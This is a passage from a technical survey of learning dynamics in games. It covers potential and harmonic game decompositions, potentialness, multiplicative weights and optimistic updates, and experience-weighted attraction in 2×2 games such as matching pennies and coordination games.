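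Row always wants to match, but Column wants to match only if α is larger than β. The arrows therefore form the matching pennies graph when α is smaller than β and the coordination graph when α is larger. They switch abruptly at α = β, while the potential and harmonic parts change gradually. The eigenvalues of the replicator dynamic at the centre, where both players show heads half the time, satisfy λ² = α² − β², so its behaviour near the centre also changes at α = β. The table keeps β at 1 and varies α.

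| α | Row's payoff | Column's payoff | Replicator dynamic near the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | m | −m | cycles, one lap in 6.3 units of time |
| 0.9 | 1.9m | −0.1m | cycles, one lap in 14.4 units |
| 1 | 2m | 0 | Column never changes, and Row moves to match Column's more likely side |
| 1.1 | 2.1m | 0.1m | almost every path leaves for HH or TT |

With α at 0.9, the potential part is nearly as large as the harmonic part, but play still cycles as in matching pennies, only more slowly because Column has a weak incentive to mismatch. Multiplying Column's payoffs by 19 makes the game exactly zero-sum and only speeds up Column's adjustment. The replicator dynamic follows closed loops for every α below 1.

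When α equals β, Row wants to match and Column is indifferent. The decomposition splits Row's incentive equally between the potential and harmonic parts. Row wants to match in both parts, while Column wants to match in the potential part and mismatch in the harmonic part, so Column's incentives cancel.

One-sided interests also occur in the three-player game that Candogan and colleagues use as their opening example, in which each player chooses one of two roads. The first player wants to avoid the other two, who don't care which road the first player takes. The second player wants to avoid the third, and the third wants to take the same road as the second. The game between the second and third players is matching pennies, so it is entirely harmonic. The first player's wish to avoid the others splits equally into a potential part and a harmonic part. In the potential part, the second and third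 players also want to avoid the first.

### Opposed and common interests

An older and simpler method splits a two-player game into a common-interest game and a zero-sum game. If A is Row's payoff table and B is Column's, both players receive (A + B)/2 in the common-interest game, while Row receives (A − B)/2 and Column receives (B − A)/2 in the zero-sum game. The two games add up to the original. For the α and β family, the common-interest game is the potential part and the zero-sum game is the harmonic part.

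For other games the two methods generally disagree. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the zero-sum game pays 2 to a lone defector and −2 to the other player, and the common-interest game pays both players 3, 2 or 1 depending on whether there are zero, one or two defectors. A player who switches to defection gains 2 in the zero-sum game and loses 1 in the common-interest game. The Prisoner's Dilemma has an exact potential and no cycles, although this split suggests a conflict between the players. The zero-sum game contains own effects, which the decomposition of Candogan and colleagues assigns to the potential part.

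In 2020, Sung-Ha Hwang and Luc Rey-Bellet published a third method, which projects games onto the different classes. According to Legacci and colleagues, this method is equivalent to the 2011 decomposition for finite games and also covers games where players choose from a continuous range of strategies.

In Shapley's game, the 3×3 example in which fictitious play fails, the strategies have no own effects and the methods agree. In one part, both players earn ½ at the six profiles that fictitious play visits and nothing at the other three. The other part is rock-paper-scissors with a stake of ½, after renaming Column's strategies. Row wins by matching Column's number, and Column wins by being one step ahead. The two parts add up to Shapley's table.

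Fictitious play converges in both parts, by Robinson's theorem for the zero-sum game and by Monderer and Shapley's theorem for the game with common interests. Fictitious play does not converge in the sum of the two, so knowing how a learning rule behaves in each part is not enough to predict its behaviour in the whole game.

### The replicator dynamic in harmonic games

Candogan and colleagues left open how the replicator dynamic behaves in harmonic games. *A Geometric Decomposition of Finite Games*, by Legacci and colleagues, answers this question by splitting the dynamic itself into a part that increases a potential function and a part that preserves volume.

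Both parts depend on how one measures distance and volume. In the players' leads, the replicator dynamic preserves volume in every game, so that measure can't distinguish harmonic games from others. Legacci and colleagues use the Shahshahani metric, in which a change of one percentage point counts for more when the probability is close to 0 or 1. With two strategies, this amounts to replacing the probability x of heads with an angle θ between 0 and 180 degrees, where cos θ = 1 − 2x. Let θ be Row's angle and ω Column's. In the α and β family, the replicator equations become

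θ′ = −(α + β) sin θ cos ω and ω′ = −(α − β) cos θ sin ω.

The expected value of m is cos θ cos ω, and the expected potential is α cos θ cos ω. The terms with α move the angles in the direction that increases this potential fastest.

The area of a small region of starting points changes at a rate equal to the rate at which θ′ grows with θ plus the rate at which ω′ grows with ω. For the β terms, these two rates are −β cos θ cos ω and +β cos θ cos ω, which cancel everywhere. For the α terms, they add up to −2α cos θ cos ω, so regions shrink where the coins mostly match and grow where they mostly differ. The dynamic preserves area everywhere only if α is zero.

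Legacci and colleagues call a game incompressible if the replicator dynamic preserves volume in this metric. They prove that, for any number of players and strategies, the incompressible games are exactly the harmonic games under the unweighted definition. This surprised them because harmonic games are defined by sums of payoff differences, and incompressible games by the geometry of the learning process. They were also surprised that the dynamic has a conserved quantity in every harmonic game, since preserving volume does not normally guarantee one. They use both properties to prove that the replicator dynamic is Poincaré recurrent in all harmonic games. Previously, recurrence was known only for zero-sum games with a fully mixed equilibrium and variations on them.

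A game can be recurrent without being incompressible. For example, the α and β games with α smaller than β have a potential part but still cycle. They are weighted harmonic, because weights of β − α for Row's strategies and β + α for Column's make the gains cancel at every profile. The second paper by Legacci and colleagues proves that all weighted harmonic games are recurrent under every continuous-time follow-the-regularised-leader rule, not just the replicator dynamic. The geometric method from the first paper does not extend easily to the other rules, because the Shahshahani metric is specific to the replicator dynamic.

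### Measuring how close a game is to having a potential

Candogan and colleagues showed that, apart from the non-strategic payoffs, the potential part is the closest potential game to the original. The distance between the two games limits the error in predictions made from the potential game. If no payoff differs by more than ε between two games, any equilibrium of one is an approximate equilibrium of the other, in which no player can gain more than 2ε by deviating.

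Bichler, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness*, turn this distance into a number between 0 and 1. They measure the size of a flow by the square root of the sum of its squares over all links, and they define

potentialness = (size of the potential flow) / (size of the potential flow + size of the harmonic flow).

Potentialness is 1 for a game with an exact potential and 0 for an unweighted harmonic game. In the α and β family, the potential and harmonic flows have sizes 4α and 4β, so potentialness is α/(α + β). The arrows switch from the matching pennies pattern to the coordination pattern when potentialness rises above one half.

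The study gives these values for well-known games:

| Game | Potentialness |
|---|---|
| Matching pennies | 0.00 |
| Shapley's game | 0.36 |
| Jordan's 2×2 game, for random parameters | 0.00 to 0.50 |
| Battle of the sexes | 0.94 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 |

The learning algorithm in the study converged to a pure equilibrium in the battle of the sexes and the Prisoner's Dilemma. The other games have no pure equilibrium.

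The 0.94 for the battle of the sexes does not fit the usual version of the game. With the payoffs in the table near the start of this section, the gains round the square are −2, 2, −3 and 3, which add up to zero, so the game has an exact potential and a potentialness of 1. Bichler and colleagues take their payoffs from a 2007 textbook, *Algorithmic Game Theory*, without printing them, and say that the game is not a potential game. A value below 1 requires some asymmetry between the players. If Column got 4 instead of 3 for football together, potentialness would be 0.92. The arrows would still form the coordination graph, so rescaling one player's payoffs would bring potentialness back to 1.

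Bichler and colleagues generated a million random games for each combination of number of players and number of strategies, drawing every payoff independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The average and spread of potentialness both fell as games became larger. Within each combination, games with higher potentialness were more likely to have a strict pure equilibrium.

They then tested learning with multiplicative weights, using a step size that shrank slowly over time. All players started by randomising evenly and had 2,000 rounds to converge. A run counted as converged if no player's payoff fell short of the best response by more than one part in a hundred million. Convergence was rare in games with a potentialness below 0.4 and usual above 0.6. Random starting points gave the same pattern. These convergence rates cover only games with at least one strict pure equilibrium, because the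 algorithm can't converge to anything else. For games with two strategies per player, they report that the share of starting points that led to convergence varied widely among games with similar potentialness.

The potentialness of a 2×2 game limits which arrow patterns it can have. Let h be the harmonic flow on each side of the square, so that the whole harmonic flow has size 2h. The arrows form a loop as long as the potential flow against the loop does not exceed h on any side. The smallest potential flow that reverses an arrow is h against the loop on one side and h/3 along it on each of the others, which gives a potentialness of 0.37. The largest that leaves the loop intact is close to 3h along the loop on one side and h against it on each of the others, which gives 0.63. Every 2×2 game below 0.37 therefore has the matching pennies graph, and no game above 0.63 does. The coordination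 graph requires the potential flow to reverse two arrows, so the potential flow must have size at least 2h and the potentialness must be at least one half. Dominance-solvable games can have any value from 0.37 to 1.

Potentialness between 0.37 and 0.63 does not determine the arrows, partly because it depends on the units of the payoffs. In the game from the last section, Row gets 3 for matching on heads and 1 for matching on tails, and Column gets 1 for any mismatch. Doubling Column's payoffs, which made that game zero-sum, lowers potentialness from 0.37 to 0.26 without changing which choices the players prefer. Potentialness also depends on how one counts strategies. If Column in matching pennies can show tails with either hand, and the two ways count as separate strategies, potentialness rises from 0 to 0.23, although the game is the same. All these games are harmonic under the weighted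 definition with suitable weights.

Bichler and colleagues also computed potentialness for two-bidder auctions and contests. It was very low for the all-pay auction, where every bidder pays their bid, win or lose, and the algorithm failed to converge. It was much higher for first-price and second-price auctions and for contests where the chance of winning is proportional to the bid, and the algorithm converged in these games.

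They then varied the weights of the potential and harmonic parts of each of these games and ran the algorithm from 100 random starts. In every game, play began to converge at the potentialness where a strict pure equilibrium appeared. This threshold differed between games and was highest for the all-pay auction. Potentialness was higher when bidders knew only their own valuation of the prize than when they knew each other's. With two or four possible valuations per bidder, the all-pay auction had a pure equilibrium, and the algorithm found it.

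A large harmonic part does not always produce cycles. Lin and colleagues study vehicles that announce a priority level at a crossing without traffic lights. Vehicles with higher levels go first, and a fixed rule breaks ties. With two vehicles and two levels, the gains around the square are 1, 1, 0 and 0, which add up to 2. The potential and harmonic flows have the same size, as they do in the α and β family at the switching point. But sequences of moves that each strictly improve a vehicle's outcome always end, and the same vehicle goes first in both pure equilibria. For eight vehicles at a two-lane intersection, the harmonic part accounts for a fifth of the total squared flow, and sequences of strictly improving moves still end.

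## Learning in discrete steps, from 2017

The replicator dynamic moves continuously, but players who meet in rounds have to change their strategies in jumps. Multiplicative weights is the replicator dynamic played in rounds. After each round, a player multiplies the probability of every strategy by e^(η × payoff), where η > 0 is the step size, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. With two strategies, the log-odds of heads change each round by η times the payoff advantage of heads over tails. Let f be Row's log-odds of heads and g Column's.

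- Matching pennies: f changes by η(4y−2) and g by −η(4x−2).
- Coordination game: f changes by η(4y−2) and g by η(4x−2).

Suppose for now that after each round both players learn exactly what heads and tails would have earned on average. The table shows both games with η = ½, starting with Row playing heads 60% of the time and Column 50%.

| Round | Pennies: Row heads | Pennies: Column heads | x(1−x)y(1−y) in pennies | Coordination: Row heads | Coordination: Column heads |
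|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 0.0600 | 60.0% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 60.0% | 45.0% | 0.0594 | 60.0% | 55.0% |
| 2 | 57.6% | 40.1% | 0.0587 | 62.4% | 59.9% |
| 3 | 52.7% | 36.5% | 0.0578 | 66.9% | 65.6% |
| 4 | 46.0% | 35.3% | 0.0567 | 73.4% | 72.8% |
| 7 | 29.7% | 51.0% | 0.0522 | 94.6% | 94.6% |
| 11 | 57.3% | 77.8% | 0.0422 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 14 | 84.5% | 53.0% | 0.0326 | 99.99% | 99.99% |

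In the coordination game, play settles at HH, as it does in continuous time. In matching pennies, play goes round the square in the usual direction but doesn't return to its starting point. After about 14 rounds, Column is back near 50%, while Row has gone from 60% heads to almost 85%. The product x(1−x)y(1−y), which the replicator dynamic conserves, falls every round.

### Why the loop opens into a spiral

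Let E = −ln(x(1−x)y(1−y)), which is smallest at the centre and grows without limit towards the edge. Plotted against the log-odds f and g, the curves of constant E are convex loops around the centre. The replicator dynamic moves along these loops. A round of multiplicative weights instead moves in a straight line along the tangent to the loop, which lies outside the loop because the loop is convex. E therefore rises every round, whatever the step size, unless play starts at the equilibrium.

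Near the equilibrium, each round multiplies the squared distance from it (in log-odds) by 1 + η², where η is the step size, and a lap takes about 2π/η rounds. The distance therefore grows by about 17% per lap when η = 0.05 and by about 3% when η = 0.01.

Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, proved that play moves away from the equilibrium in this way in every two-player zero-sum game with a fully mixed equilibrium. Their result also covers the other follow-the-regularised-leader rules, players with different step sizes, and step sizes that decrease over time, but play reaches the edge only if the decrease is slow. In matching pennies, a round adds at most 2η² to E, so if η shrinks like 1/t, the total rise is finite and play never reaches the edge.

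With the penalty that gives the projection dynamic, Legacci and colleagues calculate that each round of matching pennies multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by 1 + 16η². Once play reaches the edge of the square, it cycles through best responses forever. Under multiplicative weights no probability ever reaches zero, but the swings can still be extreme. In *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games*, Cheung (2018) shows that in a two-player zero-sum game whose only equilibrium is fully mixed, at least two of the probabilities keep rising above some fixed level and then falling below any positive number, however small.

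*Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) finds that play still drifts to the edge when players show sampled moves, such as actual coins, instead of announcing probabilities. Once play leaves a region around the equilibrium, the expected time until it returns is infinite. *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) proves that play leaves any moderate range around the equilibrium in almost all zero-sum games, though its theorem does not cover the standard rock-paper-scissors game.

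### Why the averages still converge

In continuous time, a player's regret equals the change in the logarithm of a probability. In rounds, each step adds an error of at most η²/2 to that logarithm when payoffs lie between −1 and 1. The regret of a player who starts at one half is therefore at most

ln 2/η + ηT/2

after T rounds. Adding the two players' regrets and dividing by T bounds the duality gap of the averages by 2 ln 2/(ηT) + η. Hait, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games…*, credit this link between regret and average play to Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire. If the players know that they will play 10,000 rounds, a step of about 0.012 guarantees a gap below 0.024. If they keep a fixed step forever, the first term vanishes but the bound never falls below η.

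The result in matching pennies is better than the bound. Row's log-odds change by η(4y−2) per round, so Column's average share of heads differs from one half by the total change in Row's log-odds divided by 4ηT. Far from the centre, both players use nearly pure strategies and play resembles fictitious play. Each stay near a corner lasts on average about one round longer than the one before, so the log-odds grow like √T. The gap of the averages shrinks like 1.4/√T, the same rate as in the hand-worked run of fictitious play. A small fixed step does not change this long-run rate.

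### Overshooting in the coordination game

Learning in a coordination game can go wrong when the step is too large. *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games* (Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras, 2017) studies two players who each choose one of two roads. A road costs ½ if one player uses it and 1 if both do, so each wants to avoid the other. This is the anticoordination version of the coordination game.

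The update multiplies a strategy's probability by (1−ε)^cost, with ε = 1 − e^(−10), so an extra unit of cost makes a strategy about 22,000 times less likely. If both players start with the same probability of taking the first road, almost every starting probability leads to a two-state cycle, in which each player takes the first road with a probability of about 14% in one round and 86% in the next.

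The cause is overshooting. When both players mostly use the first road, each has reason to leave it, and both shift so far that they crowd the second road instead. As the step grows, the rule approaches simultaneous best response, under which the two players switch roads together forever.

The condition is easiest to find in the coordination game with payoffs of ±1. On the line x + y = 1, where the players lean equally towards opposite sides, each round near the centre multiplies the log-odds by 1 − η. When η is below 1, play approaches the centre directly. When η is between 1 and 2, play jumps past the centre each round but still gets closer to it. When η is above 2, play moves away and ends in a cycle of two states. The road example has η = 2.5.

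Unequal costs can make the dynamics chaotic. In a second example by Palaiopanos and colleagues, the first road costs a quarter of the number of users, the second costs 1.4 times as much, and ε = 1 − e^(−40). The two players again start alike, so one number, the probability of taking the first road, describes the state. If that probability starts at one half, it is 99.8%, 51.5% and 99.7% in the next three rounds. From some start between 40% and 50%, the sequence returns to its starting value after exactly three rounds. A theorem by Tien-Yien Li and James Yorke then implies that there are cycles of every length and an uncountable set of starts that never settle into a cycle. The paths from any two starts in this set repeatedly come arbitrarily close and move apart again.

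Both results concern players who start with exactly the same probabilities, and a small difference between them is enough to end the cycle. If Row is slightly more likely than Column to take the first road, Column has more reason than Row to avoid it. The difference between their log-odds then grows in every round without changing sign, and the players end up on separate roads. The same happens in the chaotic example. In the coordination game, any start with x + y different from 1 leads to the same equilibrium as in continuous time, however large the step. The failures to settle matter mainly for identical players, such as two copies of one program that start in the same state.

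Even these cases disappear under the linear variant of multiplicative weights, which multiplies each probability by 1 − ε × cost instead of (1−ε)^cost. Palaiopanos and colleagues prove that under this rule the expected potential of every congestion game falls in every round until the probabilities stop changing, for any ε that keeps the multipliers positive. In their first example, with ε almost equal to 1, the linear rule moves two identical players almost exactly to probability one half in a single round.

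### Expanding and contracting sets of starting points

A player who does not know the exact start has to ask what happens to a whole set of possible starts. Plotted by log-odds, such a set keeps its area under the replicator dynamic in both games. In one round of multiplicative weights, the area of a small patch is multiplied by

- 1 + 16η² x(1−x)y(1−y) in matching pennies, and
- 1 − 16η² x(1−x)y(1−y) in the coordination game.

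With η = ½, the area of a patch at the centre grows by a quarter in matching pennies and shrinks by a quarter in the coordination game. Either player's update alone would slant the patch without changing its area, but the area changes when both players update at once from the old position. If Column updated after seeing Row's new strategy, the area would stay the same in both games.

Cheung and Piliouras (2019), in *Vortices Instead of Equilibria in MinMax Optimization*, proved that sets of the players' running scores grow in volume in all two-player zero-sum games, except those in which a player's gain from switching strategies never depends on what the opponent does. In a general 2×2 game, whether area grows depends on the sign of (a + b)(c + d), which also determines whether the mixed equilibrium is a saddle or a centre of rotation.

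They draw two conclusions from this expansion. First, if a set grows exponentially in volume, the distance between some of its points must also grow exponentially, so a tiny error in the starting scores soon makes later scores unpredictable. This is Lyapunov chaos, and a small error doubles in time at most of order 1/η². Second, some starting points in the set must eventually leave any region where all probabilities stay above a fixed positive number. A score can change by at most η per round, so the volume of the set can grow no faster than a power of t, and exponential growth would eventually exceed this limit.

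In matching pennies the exponential growth does not last, because x(1−x)y(1−y) approaches zero near the edge and the area then barely changes. The theorem therefore describes play before it gets close to the edge. A shrinking area also does not prove that play settles. Cheung and Piliouras point to games with a dominated strategy in which the area shrinks while the log-odds go to infinity. In the coordination game, a patch at the centre shrinks in area but still spreads out, because each step stretches it by a factor of 1 + η along one diagonal and squeezes it by a factor of 1 − η along the other.

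Cheung and Tao (2020), in *Chaos of Learning Beyond Zero-sum and Coordination via Game Decompositions*, extended the analysis to mixtures of the two kinds of game. They split each game, as in earlier work, into a zero-sum part and a common-interest part, and show that for small steps the rate of expansion is the sum of the two parts' rates. The zero-sum part always contributes expansion and the common-interest part contraction. In the family of games from the last section, with a coordination part of size α and a matching pennies part of size β, area grows at a rate proportional to β² − α². There are whole regions of the space of two-player games in which multiplicative weights is chaotic almost everywhere, so chaos is not limited to games that are exactly zero-sum.

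### The same spiral in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers encountered the cycle in a problem where one player chooses x to minimise xy and an opponent chooses y to maximise it. Both can be any number, and the solution is x = y = 0. Under gradient descent–ascent with step size η, each step changes x by −ηy and y by ηx, which multiplies the squared distance from the solution by exactly 1 + η². With a step size of 0.1, the distance doubles about every 140 steps. Multiplicative weights behaves the same way near the centre of matching pennies, apart from the direction of rotation. The problem matters for generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces fake data and another tries to tell it from real data. Cheung and Piliouras note that averaging over time seems to work well in training these networks, although the networks at each step don't necessarily converge.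 They also warn that methods built to stabilise training can settle at points that aren't even local solutions.

### The optimistic correction

One such method is the optimistic update. Instead of the last payoff, a player uses

2 × (last payoff) − (payoff before that),

which is the last payoff plus the most recent change in it. In effect, the player predicts that the next payoff will change as the last one did. With the same start and η = ½ in matching pennies, optimistic multiplicative weights behaves as follows.

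| Round | Row heads | Column heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 60.0% | 45.0% |
| 2 | 55.1% | 40.1% |
| 3 | 47.8% | 40.0% |
| 4 | 42.8% | 44.7% |
| 7 | 50.1% | 55.1% |
| 11 | 50.1% | 48.1% |
| 14 | 49.3% | 50.5% |

Play still rotates, but now it spirals inwards. The added term is the change in velocity, which points towards the centre when something moves in a circle. The straight step raises the squared distance from the centre by a fraction η² and the correction lowers it by about 2η², for a net fall of about η² per round. If payoffs arrive late, the correction needs more weight. *Learning from Delayed Feedback in Games via Extra Prediction* (2025) writes out the rule for matching pennies with payoffs m rounds old and a correction counted n times. For small steps, the same reasoning gives an inward spiral if n is greater than m + ½.

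Daskalakis and Panageas (2018), in *Last-Iterate Convergence*, proved that the current strategies converge under optimistic multiplicative weights in zero-sum games, extending earlier results for optimistic gradient descent–ascent. Cheung and Tao showed that the optimistic rule also reverses the effect on volume, contracting sets of starting points in zero-sum games and expanding them in games with common interests. They therefore call it chaotic in coordination games, although a set of starting points can expand in the space of scores while the players settle on one equilibrium.

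Convergence can be very slow, even in 2×2 games. In *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?*, Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026) showed that it slows when play is near the edge of the square. For small steps, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a fully mixed equilibrium falls in every round by an amount proportional to η² times the variance of each player's payoffs across that player's own strategies. When a player shows heads 99.9% of the time, this variance is almost zero, so progress nearly stops. An equilibrium close to a corner forces play to spend long periods there. In their runs of 1,500 rounds, play converged much more slowly in a game where the equilibrium has one player using the first strategy 90% of the time and the other 10% than in a game with its equilibrium at the centre.

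If δ is the smallest probability in the equilibrium, the convergence rate contains a factor of order e^(−1/δ), and this dependence provably cannot be avoided. The factor is about 0.14 when δ is one half, as in matching pennies, and about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ when δ is 0.01. For any number of rounds T, there is a 2×2 zero-sum game in which players who start at one half stay far from the equilibrium probabilities in all T rounds. The duality gap measures how much the players could gain by deviating, so it can be small even when their strategies are far from the equilibrium. In 2×2 games the smallest gap reached within T rounds shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T, up to a logarithmic factor. The best earlier bound was T^(−1/6).

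*Why Last-Iterate Scale-Invariant Regret Matching Converges Linearly?* (2026) studies another learning rule, regret matching, in which a player uses each strategy in proportion to how much they regret not having used it. Some versions fail to converge in a 3×3 game. The paper proves that a version with a prediction step brings the current strategies to a single equilibrium in every zero-sum game, and that the error eventually shrinks by a constant factor each round.

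### Harmonic games and noisy payoffs

Legacci and colleagues extended convergence to all harmonic games under the weighted definition, with any number of players. Their result covers the optimistic update and a related method in which players move to a trial state, observe the payoffs there, and use them to update from the original state. With small enough steps, play approaches the set of Nash equilibria and each player's regret stays below a constant. The proof cannot rely on the convex structure of zero-sum games, because the set of equilibria of a harmonic game can be curved.

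These results assume that players learn their exact expected payoffs. If Row sees only which coin Column showed, the advantage of heads is either 2 or −2, and the change since the last round is mostly random. In simulations of matching pennies, *On the Impossibility of Convergence of Mixed Strategies with No Regret Learning* (2020) found that optimistic multiplicative weights reached the equilibrium quickly with exact payoffs but kept oscillating with sampled ones. A smaller step η does not solve this, because it shrinks the correction and the noise in the same proportion. Near the centre, the correction removes a share of about η² of the squared distance per round, while the random coins add an amount also proportional to η². Legacci and colleagues leave open the case of noisy payoffs in harmonic games.

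The players know even less if each sees only a noisy payoff for the strategy they used. Hait and colleagues report Fiegel and co-authors' result that the duality gap of the current strategies then cannot shrink faster than t^(−1/3) in expectation, or t^(−1/4) with high probability, across all zero-sum games. The gap of the average strategies can shrink as fast as t^(−1/2). To learn whether a pair of strategies is an equilibrium, players have to try deviations from it, some of which are bad moves. In a 3×3 example by Hait and colleagues, the players can find the size of one small payoff only by playing pairs of strategies with a gap of more than 1.

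Hait and colleagues prove that the current strategies can also reach a rate of t^(−1/2) if the players see each other's moves as well. Their algorithm changes strategy only about log t times in t rounds. Between changes it collects data, and at each change it solves an estimated version of the game with a penalty that keeps every move in use.

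## Learning with forgetting and noise, from 2017

Fictitious play and multiplicative weights count every past round equally, while best-response dynamics counts only the latest. Experience-weighted attraction, a rule that the economists Colin Camerer and Teck-Hua Ho introduced in 1999, covers both extremes and the cases between them. Pangallo and colleagues worked out how it behaves in 2×2 games in the taxonomy they first posted in 2017 and published in *Games and Economic Behavior* in 2022.

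### The rule

Each player keeps a score for each strategy, called its attraction. In the simplest version, the player updates every score after each round:

new attraction = (1 − α) × old attraction + payoff the strategy would have earned this round.

The memory loss α is between 0 and 1. If α is 0.2, a payoff from ten rounds ago counts about a tenth as much as the latest one. The player then picks each strategy with probability proportional to e^(β × attraction), where β is the payoff sensitivity. If β is 0, the player picks both strategies with equal probability, regardless of past payoffs. If β is very large, the player almost always picks the strategy with the highest attraction.

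The rule's last two parameters are δ and κ. The parameter δ is the weight players give to forgone payoffs, which they would have earned from strategies they didn't use. The parameter κ determines whether attractions add up past payoffs (κ = 1) or average them (κ = 0). Several familiar learning rules are special cases of this one.

| Rule | α | β | δ | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-response dynamics | 1 | infinite | 1 | any |
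| Fictitious play | 0 | infinite | 1 | 0 |
| Weighted fictitious play | between 0 and 1 | infinite | 1 | 0 |
| Replicator dynamic | 0 | close to 0 | 1 | above 0 |
| Multiplicative weights | 0 | the step size | 1 | 1 |
| Reinforcement learning | any | any | 0 | any |

With δ = κ = 1, the log-odds of heads equal β times the difference between the two attractions. The rule is then multiplicative weights, except that the player shrinks the log-odds by the fraction α before each update, which pulls play back towards equal probabilities of heads and tails. Unless stated otherwise, the results below use δ = κ = 1 and assume that players learn their exact expected payoffs.

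### Four numbers for a 2×2 game

Only four numbers from the payoff table matter in this version. As before, let a and b be what Row gains by matching when Column shows heads and tails, and let c and d be the same gains for Column. Then

A = (a + b)/4, B = (a − b)/4, C = (c + d)/4, D = (c − d)/4.

If Column plays heads with probability y, heads is worth 2A(2y − 1) + 2B more to Row than tails. So A measures how strongly Row's preference depends on Column's choice, and B measures Row's bias towards heads, which doesn't depend on what Column does. Row has a dominated strategy when |B| > |A|. C and D measure the same things for Column.

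| Game | A | B | C | D | AC | BD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Coordination game | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma (payoffs 4, 3, 1, 0) | 0 | −½ | 0 | −½ | 0 | ¼ |

Pangallo and colleagues start with games in which A and C have the same size, as do B and D. They sort these games by the two products:

- If |BD| is larger than |AC|, the game is dominance-solvable.
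- If AC is positive and larger than |BD|, it is a coordination game (A and C positive) or an anticoordination game (A and C negative).
- If AC is negative and larger than |BD| in size, it has the matching pennies graph. They call these games discoordination games in the first version and cyclic games later.

A table caption in the preprint gives AC the wrong sign for discoordination games, although the example beside it has AC = −88.

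Comparing the products AC and BD can misclassify a game when the players' numbers differ in size. In an earlier example, Row gains 1 from any match, while Column always prefers heads, by 3 or by 1 depending on Row's choice, so the game is dominance-solvable. But A and C are both ½, B is 0 and D is 1, so AC is ¼ and BD is 0, as in a coordination game. Comparing B with A and D with C separately avoids the error, because D being larger than C shows that Column has a dominated strategy.

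### When players settle at the centre

In both prototypes, play can rest at the centre, but whether it returns there after a small disturbance depends on α and β.

If both players in the coordination game lean slightly towards the same side, each round multiplies their log-odds by 1 − α + β, so the lean fades if β is smaller than α and grows if β is larger. In matching pennies, each round multiplies the squared distance from the centre by (1 − α)² + β². The β² term is the outward drift of multiplicative weights, which forgetting counteracts. Play spirals in if β is smaller than √(2α − α²) and out if it is larger.

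| Memory loss α | Coordination: play leaves the centre if β exceeds | Matching pennies: play leaves the centre if β exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

These thresholds are for payoffs of 1 and −1. Doubling the payoffs has the same effect as doubling β, so players with little at stake behave like inattentive players.

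For any α strictly between 0 and 1, there is a range of β in which players settle on a side in the coordination game and at the centre in matching pennies. With α = 0.2, the two games end up as follows.

| β | Coordination game: share of heads | Matching pennies: share of heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 93% or 7% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 99.3% or 0.7% | 50% |
| 1 | above 99.99% or below 0.01% | swings between about 3% and 97% |

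At β = 1, each lap of matching pennies takes between nine and ten rounds. Forgetting limits how far the log-odds can grow, so play approaches a loop of fixed size, called a limit cycle, instead of spiraling outward as it does under multiplicative weights.

When α and β are both very small, β is below the matching pennies threshold, so any forgetting turns the closed loops of the replicator dynamic into inward spirals.

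Players don't always settle at an equilibrium. In the uneven matching pennies from the section on potential games, where a match on heads pays Row 3, the equilibrium has Row playing heads 50% of the time and Column 25%. If β equals α, play settles at 66% for Row and 42% for Column.

### Which equilibrium survives

Forgetting can also stop play from settling near one of the equilibria of a coordination game. Suppose both players earn 3 for matching on heads, 1 for matching on tails and nothing otherwise. Then A = C = 1 and B = D = ½. Both matched profiles are strict equilibria, but play can settle near TT only if β is more than about 3.6 times α. Below that ratio, play always ends up favouring heads. Pangallo and colleagues conclude that inattention can help players reach the equilibrium that is better for both.

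This doesn't hold in general, because A, B, C and D depend only on what players gain by switching, not on their total earnings. Suppose instead that the options are high and low. Both players earn 4 if both choose high, a player who chooses low earns 3 whatever the other does, and a player who chooses high alone earns nothing. A player loses 1 by switching away from an agreed high and 3 by switching away from an agreed low, so B and D are −½. By the same calculation, the resting point near high now disappears, although both players would be better off there.

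### Adding up payoffs or averaging them

Longer memory makes matching pennies less stable when players add up past payoffs, because attractions grow large and players respond more strongly. When players average past payoffs instead (κ = 0), longer memory makes the game more stable. The threshold for matching pennies is then √((2 − α)/α), which is 3 when α is 0.2 and about 14 when α is 0.01. It grows without limit as α approaches zero, which agrees with the convergence of fictitious play in 2×2 games. If β is infinite, any fixed amount of forgetting prevents convergence. Dale Stahl proved in 1988 that weighted fictitious play cycles in games like matching pennies and converges in other 2×2 games.

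Between these two settings, longer memory makes the centre more stable if α is larger than κ, and less stable if it is smaller.

In the coordination game with averaging, the threshold is β = 1 regardless of memory loss. The resting points are quantal response equilibria, in which each player's log-odds of choosing an action equal β times that action's payoff advantage. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced these equilibria in 1995 to describe players who make mistakes, but less often when a mistake would lower their payoff more.

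### Cycles and chaos

In games with the matching pennies graph, responsive players may not even cycle regularly. Pangallo and colleagues give an example in which Row wants to mismatch and Column wants to match. Each gains 11.8 from the outcome they want when the other shows heads, and 1.8 when the other shows tails. In equilibrium both show heads 13% of the time.

With β at 1, no resting point is stable at any level of memory loss. When α is between about 0.4 and 0.5, play repeats a short cycle of values. When α is below about 0.2, play is chaotic, and the probabilities wander over a wide range. In the simulations, chaos was more common with long memory (α = 0.01) than with short memory (α = 0.7), and more common when players leaned towards one side than when B and D were zero.

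This chaos doesn't require the players to start exactly alike, unlike the chaos in the last section's road example. It also persists when they see only a sampled coin each round, for α up to about 0.3.

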